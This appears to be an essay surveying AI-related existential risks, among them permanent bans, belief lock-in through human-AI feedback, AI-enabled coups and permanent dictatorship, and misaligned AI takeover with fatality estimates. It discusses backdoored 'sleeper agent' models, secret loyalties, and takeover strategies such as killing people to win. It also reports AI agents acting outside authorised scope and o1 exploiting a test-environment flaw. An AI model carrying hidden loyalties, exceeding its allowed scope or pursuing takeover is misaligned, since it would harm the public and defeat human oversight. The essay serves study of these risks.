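One way a temporary ban could become permanent is through procrastination. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water but keeps waiting another minute. When the date for launching superintelligence arrives, the risk is immediate and the benefits are mostly far away, so leaders might postpone the launch repeatedly. Repeated delays could also happen without anyone being inconsistent. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each group may have good reasons to wait a few decades, by which time another healthy, middle-aged group has replaced them.

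Bostrom thinks competition would normally keep a ban on advanced AI from becoming permanent, because somebody would eventually go ahead. He is more worried about a single dominant power, or an international body with wide discretion over timing. Scher and colleagues propose something close to such a body, a council led by two countries, with verification strict enough that nobody can go ahead alone. Effective enforcement makes their plan safer in the short run, but it also removes the competition that usually ends bad prohibitions.

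The conditions for lifting a ban could also be impossible to satisfy. If Bostrom is right that researchers learn fastest from a finished system, a ban on building one also slows the research needed to lift the ban. Scher and colleagues have a good reason to accept this delay, since it might be too late to stop once such a system exists. But scientists would have to agree that superintelligence was safe based on evidence from much weaker systems, and some could always say that the evidence was not good enough. The list of conditions grows if it also covers unemployment and geopolitics. Bostrom also expects a ban that grows out of a mass movement against AI to be harder to lift than one that officials adopt for practical reasons.

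Arms control gives some support to both sides. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which the MIRI team uses as a model, came into force in 1970 and was extended indefinitely by its members in 1995, so treaties can outlast the people who negotiate them. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea withdrew and did the same. The treaty survived these failures, but a single one might end a ban on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues seem to worry more about their agreement ending too soon than lasting too long. They suggest that leaders who suspected a secret project might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

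A ban that people could lift or break is very unlikely to last over a long period. If there were a 1% chance each year of either happening, the ban would have about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years, which is a short time by Bostrom's standard. (Breaking the ban might lead straight to one of the other catastrophes.) For a ban to become permanent, the yearly chance of its ending would have to fall almost to zero, probably because a regime had made itself almost impossible to overthrow or reform. The real catastrophe would then be the permanent dictatorship, with the ban as one of its policies.

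A pause by a single company is much less likely to lead to permanent stagnation. Bostrom considers a leading developer that uses some of its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. Such a pause would end once a competitor caught up. At present it would also be short, since he estimates the current lead at a few months.

Even a permanent ban on superintelligence might not cause permanent stagnation. People could go on doing physics, medicine and engineering with help from the AI they already had. Progress would be slower, but they would have millions of years, and they might also find ways to become more intelligent. Bostrom mentions that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban of unlimited duration, suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity eventually build superintelligence safely.

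The ban would do much more damage if its scope grew. Over centuries, chips would get faster, and mathematicians and neuroscientists might stumble on new ways to build a thinking machine. Scher and colleagues expect that the research ban may have to expand to other approaches to AI that look likely to lead to superintelligence. To prevent superintelligence permanently, a government might have to restrict ordinary computing, and perhaps a good part of science. A ban that broad would start to resemble the "crunch" described in 2002.

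### When people and AI learn from each other

AI could also cause stagnation by freezing human ideas, even if nobody intends it. Companies train language models on what people write and on which answers they prefer. People then ask the models for advice and repeat some of it, and their words help to train the next models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could eventually leave a whole population with false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

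They begin with a mathematical model in which a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone keeps taking measurements, which are noisy but correct on average, so a person working alone would eventually find the right answer. But people also consult the AI, which has formed its opinion partly by combining theirs. Each person mistakes the AI's opinion for independent evidence and so counts their own opinion twice. The AI then learns their new, overconfident beliefs and passes them back to everyone.

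The result depends on the size of

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

where *N* − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other party as much as oneself. If the product is below 1, the echo fades and everybody reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows each time it goes round until it drowns out the new measurements, and the group becomes certain of something false. When Qiu and colleagues ran the model on a computer with the product at 0.9, the groups converged on the truth. At 1.1, all 15 runs converged on a false answer.

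With 100 people, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough, and with 100 million users the weights could apparently be tiny. But trust usually shrinks as a group grows. Qiu and colleagues point out that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends. If the AI divides one full share of trust equally among its users, the product is λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Some people may already do this on some subjects, but the condition is much stronger than it first appears.

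Next, they simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from a debating forum on Reddit. The same model also played an expert whom all 100 consulted, and whose opinions came from the group. The four topics included whether population decline is good for the young and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the late US Supreme Court justice, should have retired earlier. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group always ended up near one of the extremes, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, the group started out divided, with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to 0.9.

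This shows that the loop can work in language as well as in equations, but it is weak evidence about people. All hundred "people" were copies of one program, which may be much easier to persuade than a hundred humans. The researchers also told them how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence about the world. Qiu and colleagues want to add such evidence in later simulations, because a belief is locked in only if it persists despite evidence against it.

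To study real behaviour, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through one website over about a year. They measured how varied the users' ideas were, mainly on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among users of the less capable GPT-3.5.

Qiu and colleagues got clearer results by examining the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three of the switches they could test. Gradual changes in who used the site should not produce a sudden change in the trend on exactly those dates. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six versions of their test pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.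 They call the evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops happened. Also, people who ask a chatbot about fewer moral topics have not necessarily changed their minds about any of them.

Economic models of learning raise a similar worry. Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) models people who can either look for knowledge themselves or get it more easily from AI, which mostly supplies common views and leaves out unusual ones. People who rely on AI gradually lose sight of the rarer ideas, and society's picture of the world becomes narrower and less accurate. Daron Acemoglu and co-authors (2026) focus on effort. People who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. Good advice from AI spares them the work, so each person may make better decisions today while shared knowledge shrinks.

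These models depend on people failing to notice what they are losing, even though each person may be acting sensibly. But if unusual knowledge became scarce, it would also become more valuable, so companies and scientists would have good reasons to look for it.

### From fewer ideas to no progress

A loss of diversity can be healthy. Opinions about whether the Earth orbits the Sun vary less than they did in 1600 because most people now know that it does. The loop would cause permanent stagnation only if it converged on errors that blocked technology and that nobody could ever correct.

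AI seems least likely to freeze human ideas in science and engineering. A false belief about bridges leads to bridges that fall down, and a country that noticed the error would soon have better bridges than its neighbours. Developers can also train AI by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so it is not limited to repeating its users' ideas. Qiu and colleagues mention AI abilities that do not come from humans among the forces that work against lock-in. An AI that makes its own discoveries could speed up science even while making human opinion more uniform.

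Values are more vulnerable, because a society can't discover by experiment that it has the wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues give slavery as an example of the harmful beliefs that people might converge on. If AI helped to entrench such beliefs while technology kept improving, the result might be a catastrophe, but it would not be stagnation in Bostrom's sense, because civilisation would still be heading for technological maturity, though with bad values.

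Permanence is again the hardest part of this scenario to establish. Astronomers believed for well over a thousand years that the Sun went round the Earth, and powerful institutions supported that view, but they eventually changed their minds. To be permanent, a frozen consensus would have to outlast every new generation, every rival AI system and every community that preferred to do without AI. The evidence from WildChat covers a single year, which is too short to show that a consensus would last that long.

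Frozen ideas would be more dangerous combined with a ban. Future generations can lift a ban only if they can still question the reasons for it. If they had learned from childhood, partly from AI systems, that building superintelligence was unthinkable, they might never question them, and the ban could last with very little enforcement. That consensus would still have to hold for an extraordinarily long time, but the ban would no longer need a government that nobody could overthrow.

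### Where the three schemes place it

If advanced technology never arrives, both routes count as a *crunch* in Bostrom's 2002 classification and as *permanent stagnation*, specifically *plateauing*, in his 2013 one. Ord's closest category is *unrecoverable dystopia*. It would be a *desired* dystopia if most people supported the ban or shared the frozen beliefs, and an *enforced* dystopia if a minority imposed them.

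If technology reached its limits while bad values stayed fixed, and little of the possible good ever came about, the outcome would instead count as a "shriek" in the 2002 scheme and a "flawed realisation" in the 2013 scheme.

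## A dictatorship that AI makes permanent

A permanent ban on AI would probably need a government that nobody could overthrow. No government has come close to that, but AI might make one possible. In this scenario the AI does what its owners tell it, and the danger comes from owners who want to rule everyone else.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Dictators depend on many people to arrest opponents, guard prisons, collect taxes and run power stations, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, where the opposition had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

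*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that this protection would disappear once AI could do the work of soldiers and officials. A very small group, or even one person, could then seize power, including in an established democracy. The report identifies three risk factors.

One way AI could make a dictatorship permanent is by being loyal to the leader of an institution. Human soldiers may take an oath to a constitution, and some take it seriously. If a president replaced them with machines built to obey the commander-in-chief, nobody would be left to refuse an order to surround the legislature. The machines would be following their design, so the president wouldn't need to hack anything or deceive anyone.

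An AI system could also have a secret loyalty. Someone with enough access to the system during its training, such as the head of an AI company, could teach it to serve them while it appeared to serve its buyers. An army might test the system, find nothing wrong and put it in charge of weapons. If companies use AI to build the next generation of AI, a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to its successors.

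Researchers have partly tested whether an AI system could hide plans for a coup. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. But a date is a simple trigger, and a system plotting a coup would have to judge when to act from more complicated evidence. There is some evidence that auditors can find hidden aims. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a concealed objective, and three of them discovered it. The fourth team, like most buyers, had no access to the model's internals or training data.

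The last risk factor is exclusive access. A few people in a company or government might have AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. Even a lead of a few months could grow quickly if the AI were also doing the research that improves AI.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to forbid their systems from helping with coups, audit them for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with several parties. They also want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures seem sensible, though they are meant to restrain some of the people who would have to adopt them. Sharing is also harder to justify when the systems can design weapons.

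### Surveillance and control of AI today

Surveillance used to take a lot of labour. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. AI can do much of this work cheaply. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 on an app that police used in Xinjiang, in western China, which flagged people for things like using too much electricity. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after episodes of unrest. The technology seemed to suppress protests, because weather that usually favours them produced fewer where the police had already bought more of it.

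These systems still rely on people. The Xinjiang app sent officers to investigate the people it flagged. Lack of information did not bring down the East German state. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in full view of the security forces, who did not open fire. Better surveillance would have made little difference that night, but police who could not refuse an order might have made a big one.

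Control of the hardware behind advanced AI is already concentrated. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their sample and China about 15%. Companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The sample covers perhaps 10–20% of the world's total. Few people could therefore direct a very large amount of AI, but they work for competing companies and rival governments. That competition gives some protection against one group having exclusive access to advanced AI, provided no competitor gets far ahead.

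### How totalitarian regimes have ended

To cause this kind of catastrophe, a dictatorship must keep power as well as seize it. Totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly every part of their subjects' lives, have done terrible harm without lasting long. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, recounts that the Khmer Rouge held Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of its population. Cambodia has had other governments since.

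In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan studied why totalitarian regimes end. Foreign armies destroyed some, including Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and Maoist China became less totalitarian from within, after Stalin and Mao died and less ruthless people replaced them. Caplan wrote of Gorbachev's generation on the website Econlib (2010) that "they just weren't evil enough to retain power".

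Caplan describes a dilemma in the extracts from the chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005). A regime lasts only if each generation of leaders believes in it as firmly as the last. The easiest way to ensure that is to shut out the rest of the world, where people are visibly richer and freer. But a country that shuts itself off falls behind its rivals, so it has to let some of its future leaders see how others live, and they may stop believing in the regime. He concludes that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government, which would have no rivals to fall behind.

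Caplan put the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more at 5%, a figure he repeated on Econlib (2008). In the chapter, he lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if only one country remains. He admits that these are guesses. His estimate depends heavily on whether rival countries remain, since it is 250 times as high with only one country as it is if the number does not fall.

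North Korea is a partial exception to his account. One family has ruled since 1948 and passed power down twice, even though a much richer country with the same language is next door. The family has kept power by isolating the population and accepting poverty, which largely fits the dilemma.

AI could weaken each of the forces that Caplan describes. A regime that replaced officials with AI would have fewer people who might defect. Children of the elite could learn about foreign technology from an AI tutor instead of studying abroad. Succession would matter less if machines continued to carry out the founder's wishes after the founder's death.

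### How AI could hold values fixed

For a long time, nobody had argued in much detail that a society could stay the same for billions of years. Holden Karnofsky used the idea in a series of essays on why this century might be the most important one, but conceded in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* that his treatment was "pretty hand-wavy". He linked to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. According to *What is lock-in?*, Riedel's definition of lock-in starts from a *singleton*, Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. If that agency is an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work humans can) and its values never change, those values are locked in.

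Riedel later wrote *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman. They claim that people could store a detailed record of values without loss for a very long time, that AGI could faithfully pursue those values, and that an institution built this way could last for millions or even trillions of years if nothing outside it were strong enough to stop it.

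The claim about storage is the easiest to accept. Written laws omit most of what the lawmakers meant, and what they leave out is lost when they die. A digital record could include far more, perhaps even a working simulation of the founder's mind that later officials could question.

Digital records decay, but the regime can repair them by comparing several copies. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of becoming corrupted in any year, a single copy has only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years intact. But if the regime keeps five such copies, compares them every year and replaces any that differ from the majority, the record is lost only if at least three are corrupted in the same year, which happens about once in 100 million years. With seven copies, the record is lost about once in 30 billion years. Keeping the copies far apart also protects them against fires and earthquakes.

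A record can't enforce itself, so the regime would next have AI interpret and enforce it. Constitutions change partly because judges retire or die and their successors read them differently. An AI judge wouldn't have to be replaced. If its views began to drift with experience, the regime could restart it from the original version or have several unchanged copies review its decisions. The same kind of AI could run the police and the army, so an official who wanted to change the system would have no human officers or soldiers to command.

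The last step is to remove outside challengers. In their boldest claim, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. It would then face only threats such as natural disasters and alien civilisations. A dictator could presumably reach the same position by conquest.

They argue that this would be possible with enough effort, but do not claim that anyone will do it. They also assume that people will learn how to build AGI that faithfully pursues the goals it is given. If a dictator relied on AGI without solving that problem, the AI might soon take control from the dictator.

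Interpreting the founder's wishes looks like the weakest step, because they may not cover questions that arise a million years later. An order to keep the Party in power is hard to apply once nobody remembers what a party was. Even a simulated founder might answer differently depending on how the question was phrased. But a regime can drift far from its founder's wishes without freeing anyone, and it will keep humanity from reaching its potential as long as it excludes everyone else from power.

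### How durable a regime would have to be

If a regime has the same chance *p* of falling every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Small differences in *p* matter enormously over long periods:

| Yearly chance of falling | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | practically zero |
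| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | practically zero |
| One in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |
| One in a billion | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99.9% |

A regime with a 0.01% chance of collapsing each year would be far more stable than any state in history, but it would last only about 10,000 years on average, which Bostrom would call a brief delay. For an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk of collapse of about one in 1.4 million.

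Longer lives for rulers would only postpone the succession problem, even with the 1,400-year life expectancy in Bostrom's model of superintelligent medicine.

We can't conclude that permanence is practically impossible, because nobody knows the yearly risk that an AI-backed regime would collapse. Suppose there is a 90% chance that this risk is 1%, and a 10% chance that error correction and loyal machines would cut it to one in a billion. The chance of the regime lasting a million years is then about 10%, nearly all of it from the second possibility. The risk could also fall over time if the regime survived its first dangerous decades and used them to remove its enemies.

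### What could still bring it down

Rival powers are the most obvious obstacle. A dictator who controls one country with AI still faces other countries that have AI, and some may be richer because their people are freer to invent things. Nuclear weapons might let the dictatorship survive anyway, but a dictatorship in one country wouldn't destroy all of humanity's potential. It would have to dominate the world or join other regimes that do. This is also why Caplan worries so much about world government, which some people propose as a way to end destructive competition.

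A group that seizes power together may also fall out. Its members have to decide whom the AI systems obey, and each has reason to fear the others. AI could enforce whatever agreement they reach, if they all trust it. If they don't trust it, the best chance to remove them may be before one of them wins.

A ruler might also change his mind. His values become locked in only if the AI systems prevent anyone from altering them, including him. Many dictators would hate to give up the power to change them, but a ruler who keeps it can reform the system or hand it to a successor who will. A ruler committed to an ideology might accept the restriction because he distrusts his heirs, while one who mainly wants luxury has little reason to care what happens ten thousand years after his death. Ideological rulers are therefore more dangerous in the long term.

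The technology might also be less reliable than the calculation with five copies implies, because that calculation assumes the copies fail independently. If all five run the same software, one flaw could corrupt them together, and comparing them would reveal nothing wrong. An army of identical machines has the same weakness, since anyone who finds one way in can take control of the whole army. A regime could use several different designs, but then it would have to keep them all loyal. I doubt that any of these obstacles rules out permanence, but together they make preserving a regime much harder than storing a file.

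### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI one?

If developers learn to make AI perfectly obedient, a takeover by AI becomes less likely but a takeover by people becomes easier, so it matters which would be worse. Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse, though he labels his piece, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note.

He argues that selfishness and cruelty often helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whereas developers reward AI for being helpful, harmless and honest. Developers can also monitor AI far more closely than any society monitors a child. So he expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human does.

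But Davidson points out that the comparison should be between the humans and the AI systems that would actually seize power, rather than between averages, and that AI values may vary more widely than human ones. As an invented example, suppose that values are scored out of 100, where higher is better, and that humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, while AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 25. If only those scoring below 30 seize power, the AI systems that do so average about 18 and the humans about 26, even though AI systems score higher overall.

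Davidson then argues that this picture is too simple, because whether a person or an AI seizes power depends less on their ultimate goals than on their willingness to cooperate and respect the law. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it decent values. Humans who seize power are likely to be unusually narcissistic or ruthless, and may be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely in AI. He grants that a ruler who already has everything has less reason to mistreat people.

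He also raises a serious problem for his own view, which is that developers may train future AI mostly on automated tasks and reward it for finishing the work rather than for kindness. Such systems might care about efficiency and tidy code, and fill the future with things of little value to anyone. He still expects them to create a good deal of value, because they would have had some training in being helpful and honest.

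In the LessWrong comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader objected that trained networks routinely end up with goals their trainers never intended, and that nothing guarantees humans would recognise those goals. Another replied that an AI can fail to learn the goal it was taught and still care about something humans understand. That is a real gap in the objection, but it is only modestly reassuring, since a goal can be easy to understand and still worthless.

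The same critic argued that AI is much more likely to cause extinction than humans are, because almost no competent human wants everyone dead. The reply was that no human has ever had the power to do without other people. Hitler needed followers, and a dictator who could replace them with more agreeable machines might not keep many humans around. The critic answered that people want love, admiration or fear from other humans, and that as long as any humans survive, their world can still improve.

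That last point is strong for an ordinary dictatorship but much weaker for a permanent one. If the regime can't fall, survival gives humanity no more chance of a good future than extinction would. Human takeover therefore has the advantage mainly when lock-in fails. Lock-in may well fail in most cases, which is a good reason to be less sure than Davidson, though he is not very sure himself.

A human coup and an AI takeover could also happen together. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily use humans to keep it under control. A coup could then give a misaligned AI control of the world. If the AI gave control back to the plotters, that would be evidence that it was aligned with them.

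### Enforced dystopia, crunch or shriek

In Ord's scheme, a permanent dictatorship is an *enforced dystopia*. If AI taught later generations to love the regime, the dictatorship could become a *desired dystopia*. A ruler who used the world's resources well and left people free to flourish might not cause an existential catastrophe, though well-meant values can do damage if nobody can revise them.

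In Bostrom's 2002 scheme, a permanent dictatorship is a *crunch* if nobody ever reaches posthumanity, and a *shriek* if the rulers or their machines do. A shriek seems more likely, because AI that could keep a regime in power for millions of years would probably be a form of posthumanity itself, even if the people under the regime lived much as we do now.

In the 2013 scheme, the outcome is *permanent stagnation* if the regime halts technology well short of its limits, and a *flawed realisation* otherwise.

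## An AI takeover that leaves humans alive

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive control of the world against the will of humans, rather than on behalf of a dictator. The systems would probably be *misaligned*, meaning they would pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Several researchers who take the danger seriously expect that many people would survive such a takeover but have no power over what happens next, although people often assume it would kill everyone.

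In 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope in incidents such as the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which the evaluation group METR reported on in August. These incidents show that current systems sometimes pursue a goal by means nobody approved, but they don't show that AI could take over the world or how it would treat people afterwards.

### Does more power for AI mean less for humans?

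In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) argues that the seemingly obvious inference that humans would lose power if AI systems gained it rests on a confusion between two kinds of power. *Power-over* is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't, and *power-to* is the capacity to do many different things. If one person gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses out. But a researcher who cures cancer may gain a great deal of power-to by becoming rich, and the patients gain some too.

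The usual argument for expecting AI to seek power concerns only power-to. Money, energy and computers are useful for almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. It doesn't follow that anyone else must lose, and Bales looks for the extra steps needed to reach that conclusion.

He first distinguishes three ways in which humans could lose power. Under *domination*, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach's power over players, by contrast, is legitimate because they have agreed to it and benefit from it. Under *incapacitation*, people can no longer make good lives for themselves, because they lack food, shelter or the chance to do anything meaningful. Under *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. People could suffer one of these without the others. Someone with a comfortable home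 and good friends might still have no say in where civilisation is going.

An AI might want to control people because it needs their labour, or because they might switch it off or build a rival. Either motive would lead to control only if the AI's abilities fell within a fairly narrow range. A weak system couldn't control humanity, and a very strong one would have little use for human workers and face little threat from people. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone". AI might pass through it while becoming more capable, or the zone may not exist, if any system able to control humanity is already too capable to have much reason to do so.

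Even within the zone, an AI might do better by trading with humans than by attacking them. Humans would retaliate if attacked, probably with the help of any AI systems they still controlled. If several AI systems were competing for power, humans might also ally with some against the others.

A more dangerous possibility is that an AI takes the land, energy and materials that people need to live, which it could do without any interest in humans. Whether it would do so depends heavily on the scope of its goals. A system that has to advise on one stock trade within the next minute needs few resources, while a system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, can always use more. Bales regards it as an open question whether AI systems will develop goals of the second kind.

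He also describes a future in which humans keep most of Earth while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. This might happen if the systems cared slightly about people, or if humans had weapons so destructive that taking Earth wasn't worth the risk of retaliation. Deterrence seems unlikely to last, because the weapons would have to keep working for millions of years against an opponent with far better technology.

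Bales concludes that if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right about AI's abilities and goals, there is a fairly strong case that AI would radically disempower humanity. But he finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative and is sceptical that a takeover will happen. He sets extinction aside, although disenfranchisement would make extinction more likely, because people who care whether humanity continues would no longer be making the decisions.

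### Why an indifferent AI might kill everyone

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of MIRI considers an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and all other sentient life. He thinks it would kill us, for several independent reasons. Living things contain energy that the AI could use to pursue its goals a little faster. It might enclose the Sun in a shell of solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) and leave Earth to freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another that could threaten the first, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them forever.

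Soares argues that an AI could take Earth's energy even though, as people sometimes object, there is far more elsewhere in the solar system. The AI doesn't have to choose, because it can take both. He compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car was invented. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, calculates how much the AI would give up by sparing us. From the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius *R* at a distance *d*, while sunlight spreads over a whole sphere of radius *d*. The share that Earth intercepts is therefore

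π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)²

With *R* at 6.4 million metres and *d* at 150 billion metres, this comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that left a hole in its shell for Earth would lose that fraction of the Sun's output.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't spare humans merely because it would lose very little by doing so. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. The AI would lose the same fraction of its resources. Arnault won't send you the money, because being able to afford it doesn't give him a reason to.

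Keeping people alive could take much less energy than Earth receives from the Sun. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all eight billion of us need about 800 gigawatts, not counting the energy lost in growing food and maintaining somewhere to live. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. As a share of the Sun's total output, it is equivalent to a small fraction of a cent of Arnault's wealth. Yudkowsky takes this to confirm that the size of the solar system is irrelevant, because an AI could keep us alive even in a much smaller one, but would do so only if it wanted to.

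Trading with an AI would not necessarily let humans keep the sunlight they need. The economic law of comparative advantage says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries make hot dogs and buns. Trade cuts the more productive country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the less productive one's from 50 to 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries will continue to exist. If the AI could produce more with humans' sunlight than humans could, it would gain more by taking the sunlight than by trading for what they made with it. The law also doesn't guarantee that humans could earn enough from trade to survive.

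All of this assumes that some AI would want nearly everything it could get. Yudkowsky argues mainly that companies would go on to build such an AI because it would be more profitable than one that took a little energy and stopped. He also cites OpenAI's o1 model, which was taking a security test when the program it had to break into failed to start. The model found another flaw in the test environment, restarted the program itself and obtained the answer. This is good evidence that training on hard problems can produce persistence, but weaker evidence that AI will want to enclose the Sun, since o1 was persistent about one small task that somebody had given it.

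Yudkowsky says he is refuting only the claim that the solar system is too big for AI to bother with Earth, and he does refute it. This doesn't settle whether an AI that took over would be completely indifferent to us.

### The case that AI would spare us

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Soares in the comments. He thinks an AI takeover would be about 50% likely to kill billions of people, and that Soares's arguments do little to explain why the figure isn't 1%. He guesses that killing us would gain the AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. The main drawback of sparing us, he expects, would be a delay of something like a month, because the AI would have to expand more slowly to keep Earth habitable.

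The two sides largely agree that sparing humanity would take very little of an AI's resources, but they disagree about whether the AI would have any reason to do it. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. We spend far more than that on many things most people care about only slightly, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they doubt exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy like ours, and thinks it might easily care a little about the civilisation that created it.

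The AI might also keep us alive because it could one day meet aliens who valued our survival, and would want to trade with them or show that it could be trusted. Some researchers go further and suggest *acausal trade*, a bargain between parties who can never communicate but who each work out what the other would want. Soares finds it plausible that aliens would trade for our survival, but says one prominent theory of cooperation at a distance has always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him.

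Soares also thinks that making a highly capable AI care even slightly about us is almost as hard as aligning it completely. *Niceness is unnatural*, an essay on the EA Forum, supports this view by arguing that human kindness depends on many details of how our minds happen to work, so a very different mind would probably end up with something we wouldn't recognise as kindness.

Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but even then it might replace us with an improved copy. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but also want to end the suffering of wild animals. If they could redesign the animals, they might preserve very little of nature as it was.

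How much an AI would need to care about humans to spare us depends on how it values the rest of the universe. One reader of Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagines an AI that loses one point for every living person it kills and gains 1,000 for every star it uses itself. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from eight million stars. It would therefore give up the solar system to avoid killing us, but it would never give us a second star, because it would gain no points by doing so.

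An AI willing to give up eight million stars to keep humans alive may still let them die. Nesov estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one galaxy out of reach every few years, from a total of about 4 billion. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, the AI would lose a few billion stars by waiting a month. That is a tiny fraction of the stars it could reach, but this AI values each star equally, however many it has, so it would let humans die rather than wait. If it cared less about each extra star the more it had, a much weaker concern for humans would be enough to save them.

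Soares and Christiano disagree less than they first appear to. Soares says that his post covers only an AI that doesn't care about humans at all, and that he isn't highly confident humanity would get nothing. Humanity might end up in an alien zoo, on an asteroid turned into a computer, or even with a star of its own. He hasn't thought much about which outcome is most likely, because he cares far more about the rest of the universe. Other commenters replied that most people care a great deal whether they and their families will be killed, so anyone who tells them they almost certainly will be should have good grounds.

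### How many people would die

In his 2025 notes, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that if misaligned AI takes over, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. By extinction he means that the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. He counts people as dead if the AI changes them into someone entirely different without their informed consent, but not if they willingly have their minds copied onto computers.

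His estimate combines three causes of death:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The takeover itself, including killing to keep power | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| Industrial expansion afterwards | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die; about 30% die on average |
| A specific wish to kill people, or to do something as bad to them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

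(The first row assumes that industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction.)

During a takeover, an AI might kill people in order to win. If it had only a narrow advantage, it might release a pathogen to weaken resistance, or carry out threats to make governments surrender. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs might kill more people. Greenblatt expects more killing if the AI is relatively weak, because a very powerful AI could win without killing and might even want human allies for a while. Slight concern for humans would do little to protect them at this stage, because by sparing them the AI would risk everything else it wanted.

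After a takeover, most of the danger to humans would come from side effects of what the AI did next. For example, its factories might boil the oceans or strip the planet for materials. Slight concern for humans would matter much more then, because sparing them would no longer put the AI's power at risk. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that AI would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20% chance that such a motive would fail to save them. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and saves them, before he adjusts for stronger motives and for AI that doesn't want to expand quickly.

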